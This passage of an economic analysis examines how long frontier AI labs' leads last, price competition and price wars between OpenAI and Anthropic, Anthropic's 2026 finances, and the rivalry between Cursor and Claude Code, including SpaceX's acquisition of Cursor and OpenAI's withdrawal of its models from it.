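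Competitors can't start copying a model until they can query it. They then need time to collect answers, train, test and release. A lab that keeps a model to itself for three months, and whose competitors take three more to copy it, has a six-month lead. Selling only a first-party product would slow the copying without ending it, because a tool that returns a marked-up contract reveals less than an API that answers any question.

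It is hard to say how many months distillation saves. Thompson treats it as a main reason why leads don't last but gives no figure, and Chinese labs also do their own research. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder, so Chinese companies are falling behind. Raschka's figures don't yet show them falling behind. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, though new controls could take a release or two to show an effect.

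Anthropic's lead also seems to depend less on giant training runs than outsiders had assumed. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 computing operations to train, and many far less. If good data and methods matter more than computing power, a follower with fewer chips has a better chance of catching up, provided it can learn what those data and methods are.

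### What a lab can build in three, six or twelve months

Software is the quickest of the three businesses to enter. Anthropic released its first legal plugin in February 2026 and had a set of twelve in May. Trading takes longer. Abramovitch guessed that a lab could be making $1 billion a year from trading in under a year, and nine months is a reasonable working figure. A new drug usually takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval.

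| Lead | Software product | Trading operation | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A first version on sale | Still hiring and testing | Part of the search for a molecule |
| 6 months | A few months of sales with the better model | Still building | Perhaps a promising molecule |
| 12 months | Time to sign and renew some contracts | About three months of trading | A molecule, with nearly all the trials to come |

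The trading example in the previous section shows how much the delay matters. The lab in that example made $5 billion in a year before costs, so in three months it would make $1.25 billion. After $1 billion in entry costs and $0.5 billion in sales lost elsewhere, it would lose $250 million over the year, whereas selling access would have earned $800 million.

But a lab that keeps releasing better models can stay three months ahead for years. It has to build the trading desk only once, so from the second year it could earn $4.5 billion a year, as long as it stayed ahead. In October 2026 two labs shared first place, so neither could have counted on staying ahead.

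A lead can also outlast the model behind it if the lab uses that lead to gain something a competitor can't get by training a better model. In software, this mostly means customers, such as a legal team that has already taught Claude its house rules. Thompson adds usage data, which he considers the most powerful means of improving models. When Anthropic launched Fable, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, including data from enterprise customers it had promised not to keep. It said it would not train on the data, but Thompson expects that to change.

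Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants customers to avoid this kind of dependence. In an essay that Thompson quotes, he argues that companies should build their own tests and learning systems so that they can replace the model without losing what it has learned about their work. If customers followed this advice, a lab with a six-month lead would gain little more than a few months of extra sales.

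A temporary lead in trading leaves a lab with the least, because the edge disappears when others catch up and the lab keeps only the profits, the staff and any data it has bought. In drug discovery, by contrast, the lead has to last only until the lab finds a molecule and files a patent, which can protect the molecule long after the model is obsolete. The lab would then face years of trials in which a better model might help little.

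### Could AI research make leads grow?

Labs already use their models to help build the next ones, and a lab with a stronger model should get more help. That could widen the leader's advantage but doesn't guarantee it.

If two labs follow the same path four months apart, the leader speeds up first when AI begins to accelerate research, and the follower does the same four months later. The lead stays at four months, but the capability gap widens because each month brings more progress. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models equals 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress ran twice as fast, a four-month lag would equal 16 points.

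The lead, measured in months, grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. The follower may be slower because it has fewer chips, or because it relied on the leader's public models for its own research and then lost access to them. Anthropic's limit on frontier AI work has this second effect on a small scale. But followers also benefit from published methods, staff who change employers, and distillation.

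In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) discusses estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Its model suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait before labs use new models for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, while Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. By this estimate, when researchers can start using a new model matters far more than a few weeks' delay to one training run. The model forecasts when capabilities arrive, not the gap between labs, and Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain. Still, a lab that waited while its rivals didn't would lose part of its lead. Even Anthropic's 14-day version, kept up throughout, would set a lab back about two weeks, which is noticeable when leads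 are rarely more than a few months.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. A lab that kept its best model for its own products would then have to do without it in research as well.

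## Does competition between models push their price down to cost?

When the leading labs are only a few months apart, most customers can choose between several models of about the same quality. In economic theory, sellers in that position undercut each other until the price falls to cost, a result known as the Bertrand paradox after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

Suppose two labs sell equally good models. Each spends $2 on computing to produce a million tokens, and customers want 100 million tokens at any price up to $10 per million. If both labs charge $10 and split the market, each makes $400 in profit. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it gets every customer and makes $790. The other responds with $9.80, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $2 and neither makes a profit. A single lab could have charged $10 and made $800, so adding one equal competitor eliminates all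 the profit.

Small changes to the example bring some profit back. If customers would pay 20% more for the better of two models, as Abramovitch guessed, the better lab can charge $2.40 while its rival charges $2. A shortage of chips raises profits much more. Suppose each lab can serve only 60 of the 100 million tokens. A lab that let its rival undercut it could still sell 40 million tokens at $10, for a profit of $320. Selling its full 60 million below $7.33 would earn less, so neither lab would go below that price, which is more than three times cost.

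### How well do AI models fit the theory?

Narayanan and Kapur think AI models are unusually well suited to the kind of competition that pushes prices down to cost. At least three labs have models that perform about equally, and hundreds of benchmarks let customers compare them. Apple, by contrast, avoids such comparisons by selling its devices on qualities that nobody can measure. The labs' costs are similar too, since new training methods spread quickly. A lab can serve customers anywhere, unlike a railway with a local monopoly. Labs can change prices whenever they like, and they would struggle to collude because cheaper, slightly weaker models would take their customers. Routing software also lets a developer send the same request to a different lab with almost no work.

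The pricing condition held up well in 2026. Bertrand's sellers set their prices once, but real companies compete repeatedly and could learn not to undercut each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was instead considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them.

The evidence on switching is less direct. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, on companies buying AI tools for the first time. OpenAI led Anthropic 60 to 40 in these companies' spending in early December 2025, but by mid-March Anthropic had over 73%. Neither lab could count on its earlier popularity to win new customers, but the data don't show whether existing customers switch, because first-time buyers have nothing to switch from. Similarity between models is the most disputed condition,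 because many companies kept paying for the best one.

### Could the labs make it up in volume?

Narayanan and Kapur calculate that recovering $4 trillion of infrastructure spending over five years takes $0.8 trillion of profit a year. At a 5% profit margin, that requires $16 trillion of revenue a year. Recovering $8 trillion requires $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output.

The division is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculation also counts the datacentre investment twice by using net margin to recover the whole amount. Net margin is what remains after all costs, and companies normally count their datacentres as a cost, spread over the years they expect to use them. A company with a 5% net margin has therefore already deducted that year's share of its chips and buildings.

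We can also do the sum by treating infrastructure as a share of revenue. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). The last row of the table assumes that the whole industry spends the same share and that all of it goes toward the $4 trillion to $8 trillion.

| Assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| 5% net margin, five years | $16–32 trillion |
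| 5% net margin, ten years | $8–16 trillion |
| 20% net margin, five years | $4–8 trillion |
| Infrastructure takes 58% of revenue, five years | $1.4–2.8 trillion |

The last row is a little low, since part of that 58% pays for electricity and for the cloud companies' profits. It is still less than a tenth of Narayanan and Kapur's figure. But even $1.4 trillion is about twenty times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, which was about $68 billion. Their doubts about selling tokens at thin margins still hold after the correction, though the target no longer looks absurd.

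### Six industries that built first

Narayanan and Kapur also compare AI with six industries that needed huge investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, competition or regulation ruined the builders or left them with thin margins, and most of the gains went to businesses that used what they had built. During the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit.

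American railways earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital until 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Once capacity caught up, many went bankrupt. Narayanan and Kapur think AI is still at an early stage of the same pattern, so today's losses and profits are weak evidence of how profitable the industry will eventually be.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing kept competition from pushing their prices down to cost. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave by selling services that work only on their own systems, charging to move data out, and signing customers to spending commitments. The Taiwanese company TSMC gained a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. This comparison suggests that labs can protect their prices either by dominating the market or by becoming more like enterprise software, which has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

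Two exceptions out of six is a lot, and one of them, cloud computing, is the closest of the six to AI. Cloud providers also still profit from AI: Amazon's cloud margins rose by about two percentage points in early 2026, mainly because its customers spent more on Claude (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). There is another possible explanation for the other four cases, too. Kshirsagar, the Princeton researcher who linked weak model profits to the labs' move into products, thinks railways, electricity and telecoms earned so little mainly because of regulation. If so, they are a poor guide to labs, whose prices no regulator sets.

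### The case that prices will hold

The most confident case against this view comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and datacentres. In May 2026, its *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen that year from 38% to over 70%. Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, but better chips and software cut its costs faster. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which raised the average price of a token despite the cut.

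SemiAnalysis gives two reasons why competition won't remove these margins. First, customers pay for the best model regardless of benchmark results. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus, yet SemiAnalysis saw little effect on Opus's price. It was itself spending on Claude at a rate of $10.95 million a year and would have paid far more for a faster version of the strongest model. Second, chips are scarce. No lab could serve the whole market, so none could take all its rivals' customers by cutting prices, as in the example with 60 million tokens.

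List prices are misleading for AI agents because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and labs charge much less for text they have recently processed, called cached input. SemiAnalysis's coding agents took in about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and over 90% of the input was cached. With 90% cached, Opus prices average about $1.03 per million tokens, close to the firm's estimate of $0.99 and far below the list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output.

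Data from that spring supported them. YipitData's *AI & Software* reported that the effective price of tokens had fallen only 6% since the start of 2026, after falling 39% in the second half of 2025, and that large companies were moving toward the more expensive models.

The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, agree that computing is scarce, but they expect the profit to go to the companies that control the supply. They argue that labs are stuck between customers who can leave immediately and suppliers who are close to monopolists. AI chips took 9% of TSMC's output on its 3-nanometre process in 2025, and are projected to take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nishball and colleagues were puzzled that TSMC and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had barely raised prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think both companies are letting the market grow so that they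 can take more profit later. If so, the labs' margins in early 2026 depended partly on TSMC and Nvidia not raising prices further.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the rest of the profit to go to whoever reorganises work around the models. For example, a tax authority can already use a model to find suspicious returns, but a better model won't help it much, because every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification and can go to appeal. The US government spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, but more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. On this view, a company like Harvey, which helps law firms change how they work, has a stronger position than the lab that supplies its model. Narayanan and Kapur object that a lab can take on that work itself. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that labs might keep an advantage in some fields,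 such as coding, by learning from how customers use their products.

### Then prices fell

The calm in prices ended on July 30, when OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the next two months undercutting each other (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). OpenAI's chart showed that without the cut, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro would have cost less than Luna for each task.

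The best measure of competition is the price of a fixed level of ability. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports. Two newer examples are from September 2026. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra in his own use, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1. The last column applies SemiAnalysis's mix of tokens to the prices Woolf lists.

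| Model | Released | Input | Output | Cached input | Typical agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $2.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $1.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.64 |

(Prices are per million tokens.)

Within a month, OpenAI was selling roughly the same ability for 84% less, and Anthropic for 54% less. In October, OpenAI also halved the price of its mid-sized Terra model on the day Anthropic filed to go public, according to *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026).

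Falling prices don't prove that margins are falling, because costs may be falling too. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 takes less computing to run than Opus 5, and both labs said they were passing savings on to customers. But a company without competitors could have kept those savings. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, called the price cuts a price war that was reducing the labs' ability to profit.

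The average price customers paid also fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Part of that drop came from customers choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% to 45% in a month, and the heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, as Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data.

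Lower prices needn't hurt the labs if customers buy enough extra tokens, and for most of 2026 they did. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, the average price fell 83% between early January and mid-November while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). But a 1% price cut went with a 5.5% rise in use in the second quarter and only a 1.2% rise by the fourth. If that rise fell below 1%, further price cuts would reduce total spending. OpenRouter's customers shop around more than most, so large companies may respond differently. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that AI spending among Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October but grew only 1.65% that month.

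### When is the cheaper model good enough?

Companies had begun to complain about AI bills well before the price war. Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget early in the year (Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and in a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported AI cost savings below 10% (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). Some companies looked for alternatives, including Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which kept its costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models (Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*).

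Whether a cheap model saves money depends on the cost of its failures. Suppose an open-weight model passes 65% of a company's coding tasks at 10 cents each, while the best closed model passes 85% at $1 each. Over 100 tasks, the cheap model saves $90 but fails 20 more times. If a person has to fix each failure, the cheap model costs less overall only when a fix costs less than $4.50, and few programmers can fix one for that. If an automatic test catches the failures, the company can try the cheap model first and send only the 35 failed tasks to the stronger one. That costs $45 instead of $100 and should solve at least as many tasks as the stronger model alone.

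This explains how SemiAnalysis and the cost-cutters can both be right. Customers will keep paying for the best model where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, as in a merger agreement. Where software can check the result, price matters more and the cheap model gets most of the work. Labs therefore face the strongest price competition in tasks that are easy to verify. These include much of coding, where labs have built their most successful products.

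### What the labs earn

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give the clearest view of a lab's finances. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) with 吕's computing figure for the third quarter and the adjusted margins from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

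| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The donation-matching charges alone came to $2 billion in the third quarter, so without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

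Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, while its spending on computing rose by $4.3 billion. Price competition therefore hurt Anthropic much less than the chip shortage, which led it to spend $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. SemiAnalysis had treated the shortage as protecting the labs' prices, but it also raised their costs. Third-quarter revenue shows little effect from the cheaper Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released only on September 22.

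These margins are also lower than SemiAnalysis's 70% estimate, which counts only the cost of answering customers. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* points out that labs usually leave training costs out of gross margin. In Bertrand's example, price falls to the cost of producing one more token, which would leave nothing to pay for training the next model. Richer competitors such as Google can hold prices down with money from their other businesses. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) judged in July that the lowest prices on the market were already below the cost of serving customers. OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, according to 吕's October article.

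Long-term contracts could make a price war worse. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with roughly $70 billion due by September 2027. Tully reports that the company can't cancel 70% of its largest deals by value. Once a lab has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, serving another customer costs it almost nothing extra, and any price above that extra cost is better than leaving the chips idle. This doesn't matter while chips are scarce, but if the new datacentres outrun demand, the lowest token price a lab would accept would fall well below what the chips cost.

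### Cheap models help both sides

A lab that can't earn much from tokens has more reason to sell products. IBM similarly moved into services when computer hardware became a commodity, and eventually sold its PC division. Telecoms companies tried a similar move and failed, and internet companies built the profitable services on their networks. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* warned in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were going from competing with a few model makers to competing with everybody who sells software.

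Price competition also shrinks the labs' cost advantage over the businesses built on their models. Suppose reviewing a batch of contracts uses $20 of computing. A lab with a 70% gross margin charges $67 for the tokens, so a legal software company pays $47 more than the lab spends to do the same review with its own legal product. If competition cuts the price to $25, the gap falls to $5, and the lab has to win on product quality or access to customers.

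Application companies gain other suppliers as well. A company that can move its routine work to an open-weight model has less to fear from a price rise, or from a lab cutting it off. It may not keep the savings, though, because its competitors also pay less for tokens. If their products are similar, competition will push their prices down, as it did the labs' prices.

How this affects a lab's choice depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Alex Kantrowitz proposed in Big Technology that a lab should sell models when it is far ahead, sell products when it is level, and perhaps keep its best model to itself when it is slightly ahead. Events in 2026 can test this rule.

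Events in spring 2026 partly support his advice for a lab far ahead. Anthropic had the model that businesses most wanted, and it sold access at rising margins. But it also sold Claude Code. And in trading, where sharing an edge destroys it, a lab far ahead has the most to gain from keeping its model to itself. In the autumn, when the labs were level, they pushed their products but kept selling their models, since a lab that withheld its model would have lost customers to the other.

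A narrow lead is the hard case, and the labs' public releases barely produced one. OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and the two labs released their cheaper models on the same day. No company can build a product in two days. Kantrowitz's advice would apply only to a lead that lasts months and that customers can notice in a finished product.

If a lab had such a lead, a price war would strengthen the case for keeping its best model for its own products. In the earlier software example, the lab made $20 billion by selling its best model to everyone and $18.7 billion by selling a weaker one and keeping the best for itself. Suppose competition cuts the share of value that the lab collects from customers to 10%, down from 20%. Selling the best model then brings in $10 billion. Keeping it brings in $10.8 billion, made up of $8.3 billion from the weaker model and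 $3 billion from the lab's own products, less $0.5 billion in lost sales. With these invented numbers, keeping the best model earns more once the lab's share falls below about 14%.

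## What has happened where labs sell their own software?

Coding is the clearest test so far of what happens when a lab competes with its customers. Anthropic has sold a programming tool for almost two years, and the tool's best-known competitor built its business largely on Anthropic's models.

### How Cursor grew, and what Claude Code changed

Four friends from MIT founded Cursor in 2022 to help mechanical engineers design parts. They knew little about mechanical engineering and soon switched to a code editor in which AI models suggest and rewrite code while a programmer works. Cursor grew quickly, passing $100 million in annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with 20 employees and no sales staff, according to Forbes' *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026).

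Early in 2025 Anthropic called Cursor, then its largest customer, to preview Claude Code. It ran in the command line, a text window where programmers type instructions, so it didn't look like a competitor to Cursor, which is a code editor. Anthropic launched it that February and opened it to the general public in May. That same year, Anthropic gave Cursor early access to the models that Claude Code also ran on, and used Cursor's feedback to improve them.

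Then the models got good enough to make an editor less necessary. Over the holidays at the end of 2025, Cursor's staff tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found that developers no longer had to review every line it wrote. They could ask an agent for a whole feature and come back when it was done. On January 5, Cursor's leaders called a meeting titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model the company's first priority. Cursor could pay to use Opus 4.5 like everyone else, but Claude Code already suited this way of working, while Cursor had to rebuild its product to support it.

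The two products' annualized revenue can be pieced together from Forbes, Anthropic and the research firm Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances.

| | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $0.1 billion | Not yet launched |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Roughly $1.2 billion |
| February to early March 2026 | Over $2 billion | Over $2.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | No figure |

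(Claude Code's figure for the end of 2025 follows from Anthropic's statement in February that its revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year.)

Cursor and Claude Code both grew very quickly, so Claude Code can't have grown mainly by taking Cursor's customers. One IT consulting firm, for example, paid Cursor about $200,000 in the year to May 2026 and expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025. Even if it had switched all of its Cursor spending to Anthropic, that would explain only about 2% of the new total.

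Some customers did leave Cursor. More than 90 employees at Valon, a mortgage start-up, cancelled their subscriptions in February 2026 and moved to Claude Code. A Cursor investor told Fortune in March that several start-ups in his portfolio were moving away from it, and its head of engineering had left too. Ramp's card data still showed Cursor's revenue growing in February, but the share of businesses buying AI products that used it had fallen slightly. At about that time, Brookings cited an estimate that Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market and together held over 70% of it.

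Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Cursor* shows a much wider gap, attributing 12.5 million public GitHub commits (saved code changes) to Claude and 1.1 million to Cursor. The comparison probably overstates Claude's lead, because programmers who work in Cursor's editor often save the code under their own names.

Large companies were slower to leave. Forbes' source said Cursor had lost only one or two enterprise customers, and Fortune reported in June that its enterprise business had tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Sacra estimated that large corporate buyers brought in about 60% of its revenue by then. Cursor was losing some of the start-ups that had made it famous and replacing them with bigger customers, which take longer to sign up and to leave.

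### How a flat subscription squeezes a rival

Cursor pays Anthropic for each token its customers use on Claude. Anthropic's subscribers pay a flat $20, $100 or $200 a month and can use Claude Code up to a limit. Cursor estimated that a $200 Claude plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025, Forbes reported. By early 2026 the figure was about $5,000, according to someone who had seen similar analyses. Cursor's $200 plan includes $400 of use at API prices, according to Amplifying.

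The $5,000 is the most computing a subscriber could use, and Forbes doesn't explain how the analysts valued it. If they used API prices, the only prices outsiders can see, that computing would cost Anthropic about $1,500 at the 70% gross margin SemiAnalysis estimated. Anthropic would still lose money on such a customer, but much less than if the computing cost it $5,000.

A lab can profit from this plan when a rival can't, even if both have identical customers. Suppose each sells a $200 plan to ten developers, for $2,000 in all. Nine of the developers each use $100 of tokens a month at API prices, and the tenth uses far more. The tokens cost the lab 30% of the API price, while the rival pays the full price.

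| | Tenth developer uses $1,000 | Tenth developer uses $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used by all ten, at API prices | $1,900 | $5,900 |
| Lab's cost | $570 | $1,770 |
| Left for the lab | $1,430 | $230 |
| Rival's cost | $1,900 | $5,900 |
| Left for the rival | $100 | −$3,900 |

The lab's light users cover the cost of its heavy user. The rival has the same light users but pays API prices, so those users cover far less. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and American and European law treat it differently.

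A company competing with a lab's own software can protect itself by charging for use, as Cursor did when it moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that Sanofi, a drug company, and Druva, a security vendor, then faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Cursor asked an IT consulting firm for about $1.5 million for the same 800 licences and the same usage, then settled for $250,000. If that usage cost Cursor anywhere near $1.5 million, it kept the customer at a heavy loss. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might not renew, adding, "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

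The squeeze should be weaker at large companies. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan costs $20 a seat each month plus usage at API rates, according to Sacra's profile of Anthropic, so it includes no cheap usage allowance. A company that resells Claude pays the same API rates, unless it negotiates a discount, and has to add its own margin. Its disadvantage is therefore much smaller than the one in the table. This difference may help explain why start-ups left Cursor sooner than large companies did.

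In June 2026 Anthropic moved automated use and outside tools out of its normal subscription limits. Automated agents can run all night, so a flat-price plan that covers them can lose a lot of money, and Anthropic had good reason to stop offering one whether or not it wanted to hurt competitors. The change also affected competition, because developers could no longer use the full allowance of a Claude plan in another company's tool. The cheapest way to use Claude heavily was then to work interactively in Anthropic's own product.

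Constantin also describes unhappy Cursor customers that switched to open-source harnesses instead of a product from Anthropic or another lab. A harness is the software that feeds a model files and carries out its commands, and these companies use theirs to send work to cheaper models. Some of them say this cut their coding bills by as much as 97%, and some also spend less with the labs.

### Composer and the sale to SpaceX

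Cursor also tried to rely less on the labs' models by building its own, called Composer. About 20 of its researchers make them by further training Chinese open-weight models on Cursor's data. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor says more than 85% of the model is its own work.

If the rival in the table used a cheaper model that could serve its ten developers at a fifth of the API price, its tokens would cost $1,180 instead of $5,900, and it would have $820 left instead of losing $3,900. Cursor seems to have used Composer more to improve its margins than to undercut the labs. In March 2026 it charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Composer 1.5, twice what it charged for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and Composer was still the second most popular model on Cursor's platform.

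It's unclear how much this helped Cursor. Sacra estimated that Cursor had a slight gross profit by April 2026, thanks to Composer and to sending work to cheaper models. But Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts the gross margin at about −20%, which would be a loss of $800 million a year on $4 billion of revenue. By either estimate, Cursor spent nearly all of its revenue, or more, on supplying its service. Much of that would have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so Cursor's rapid growth also added to their revenue.

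Cursor needed far more chips to build better models, and Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had them. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI lab, xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. The sale happened in stages, so accounts date it anywhere from April to August 2026. WTOP reported that in April SpaceX said it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to work together. SpaceX exercised its option to buy on June 16, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It completed the purchase on August 14, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

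Anthropic at least partly displaced Cursor, because it took some of Cursor's customers and made it hard for Cursor to earn a margin. The sale is harder to judge, because it counts as displacement only if the owners had no good way to continue alone. It doesn't look like a rescue, since they got about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025, and revenue had more than tripled since then. But Cursor made almost no gross profit, so it couldn't pay for frontier-scale training out of its own earnings, and its largest suppliers were also its largest competitors. The owners could probably have raised more money and continued for a while, but it is doubtful that Cursor could have become profitable without a richer partner.

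Cursor survived as a product but lost its independence, and it too is now a lab's first-party product. It has cited a model called Grok 4.6 as an early sign of what it and SpaceX can build together, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

### When a lab stops supplying

OpenAI responded to the sale within two weeks. On Friday, August 28, it told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed a cut-off on November 12, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Some reports date the announcement to Saturday, August 29, but The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* also dates it to Friday night. Cursor kept the OpenAI models it already had until the cut-off, but OpenAI refused to supply new ones. Cursor therefore did not get GPT-6 Astra, which came out six days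 after the announcement, on September 3.

OpenAI gave trust as its reason for withdrawing from Cursor. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI did not mention Codex, its own coding agent, but IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon.

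Withholding models may not be a very effective weapon. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor if they bring their own API keys. Cursor also has Grok, so Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, thinks OpenAI has less leverage than it appears to. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would devote more computing to Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI.

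Anthropic's August 2026 offer of more computing to Cursor, by then owned by xAI's parent, is surprising given its record. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf as OpenAI prepared to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Brookings points out that Anthropic was also about to sell Claude Code to the same developers as Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another coding start-up, Cognition, bought what remained. Anthropic then cut off OpenAI in August 2025 for using Claude in tests ahead of GPT-5's launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

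One possible reason is that Anthropic needs SpaceX's computing, for which it agreed in May to pay close to $45 billion, or roughly $15 billion a year. Cursor's customers also bring Anthropic revenue that would otherwise go to Grok or to whichever lab still supplied Cursor.

Labs cut off both Windsurf and Cursor when another lab was buying them or had just bought them. Until then, both companies had kept their access while competing with the labs' own tools, and OpenAI had supplied its new GPT-5.6 models to Cursor while promoting Codex. Anthropic's terms allow it to cut off any customer that builds a competing product, but in coding it hasn't done so to an independent company of any size. Two cases are too few to rely on, but if the pattern holds, an application company has less to fear while it stays independent, and can lose access to other labs' models if it sells itself to one. That would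 make it worth less to the labs, which are the buyers with the most money.

### Legal, design and office work

Anthropic extended its approach from coding to other office work with Claude Cowork, a version of its agent for people who don't program. The plugins it released for Cowork in February 2026 handled routine legal and financial documents and set off the fall in legal publishers' shares.

Investors could have cut those prices sharply without expecting disaster. A simple way to value a steady company is to divide next year's profit by the difference between the return investors want and the annual growth they expect. If they want 8% and expect profits to grow 3% a year, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If the plugins persuade them that growth will be 2% instead, it is worth 16.7 times that profit, so the price drops by 17% even if no subscribers have cancelled.

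In response, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had announced integrations with Claude by the end of March and called them partnerships, according to Legal Geek's *AI game plans*. Both companies already worked with OpenAI's models. Thomson Reuters is also testing its own model.

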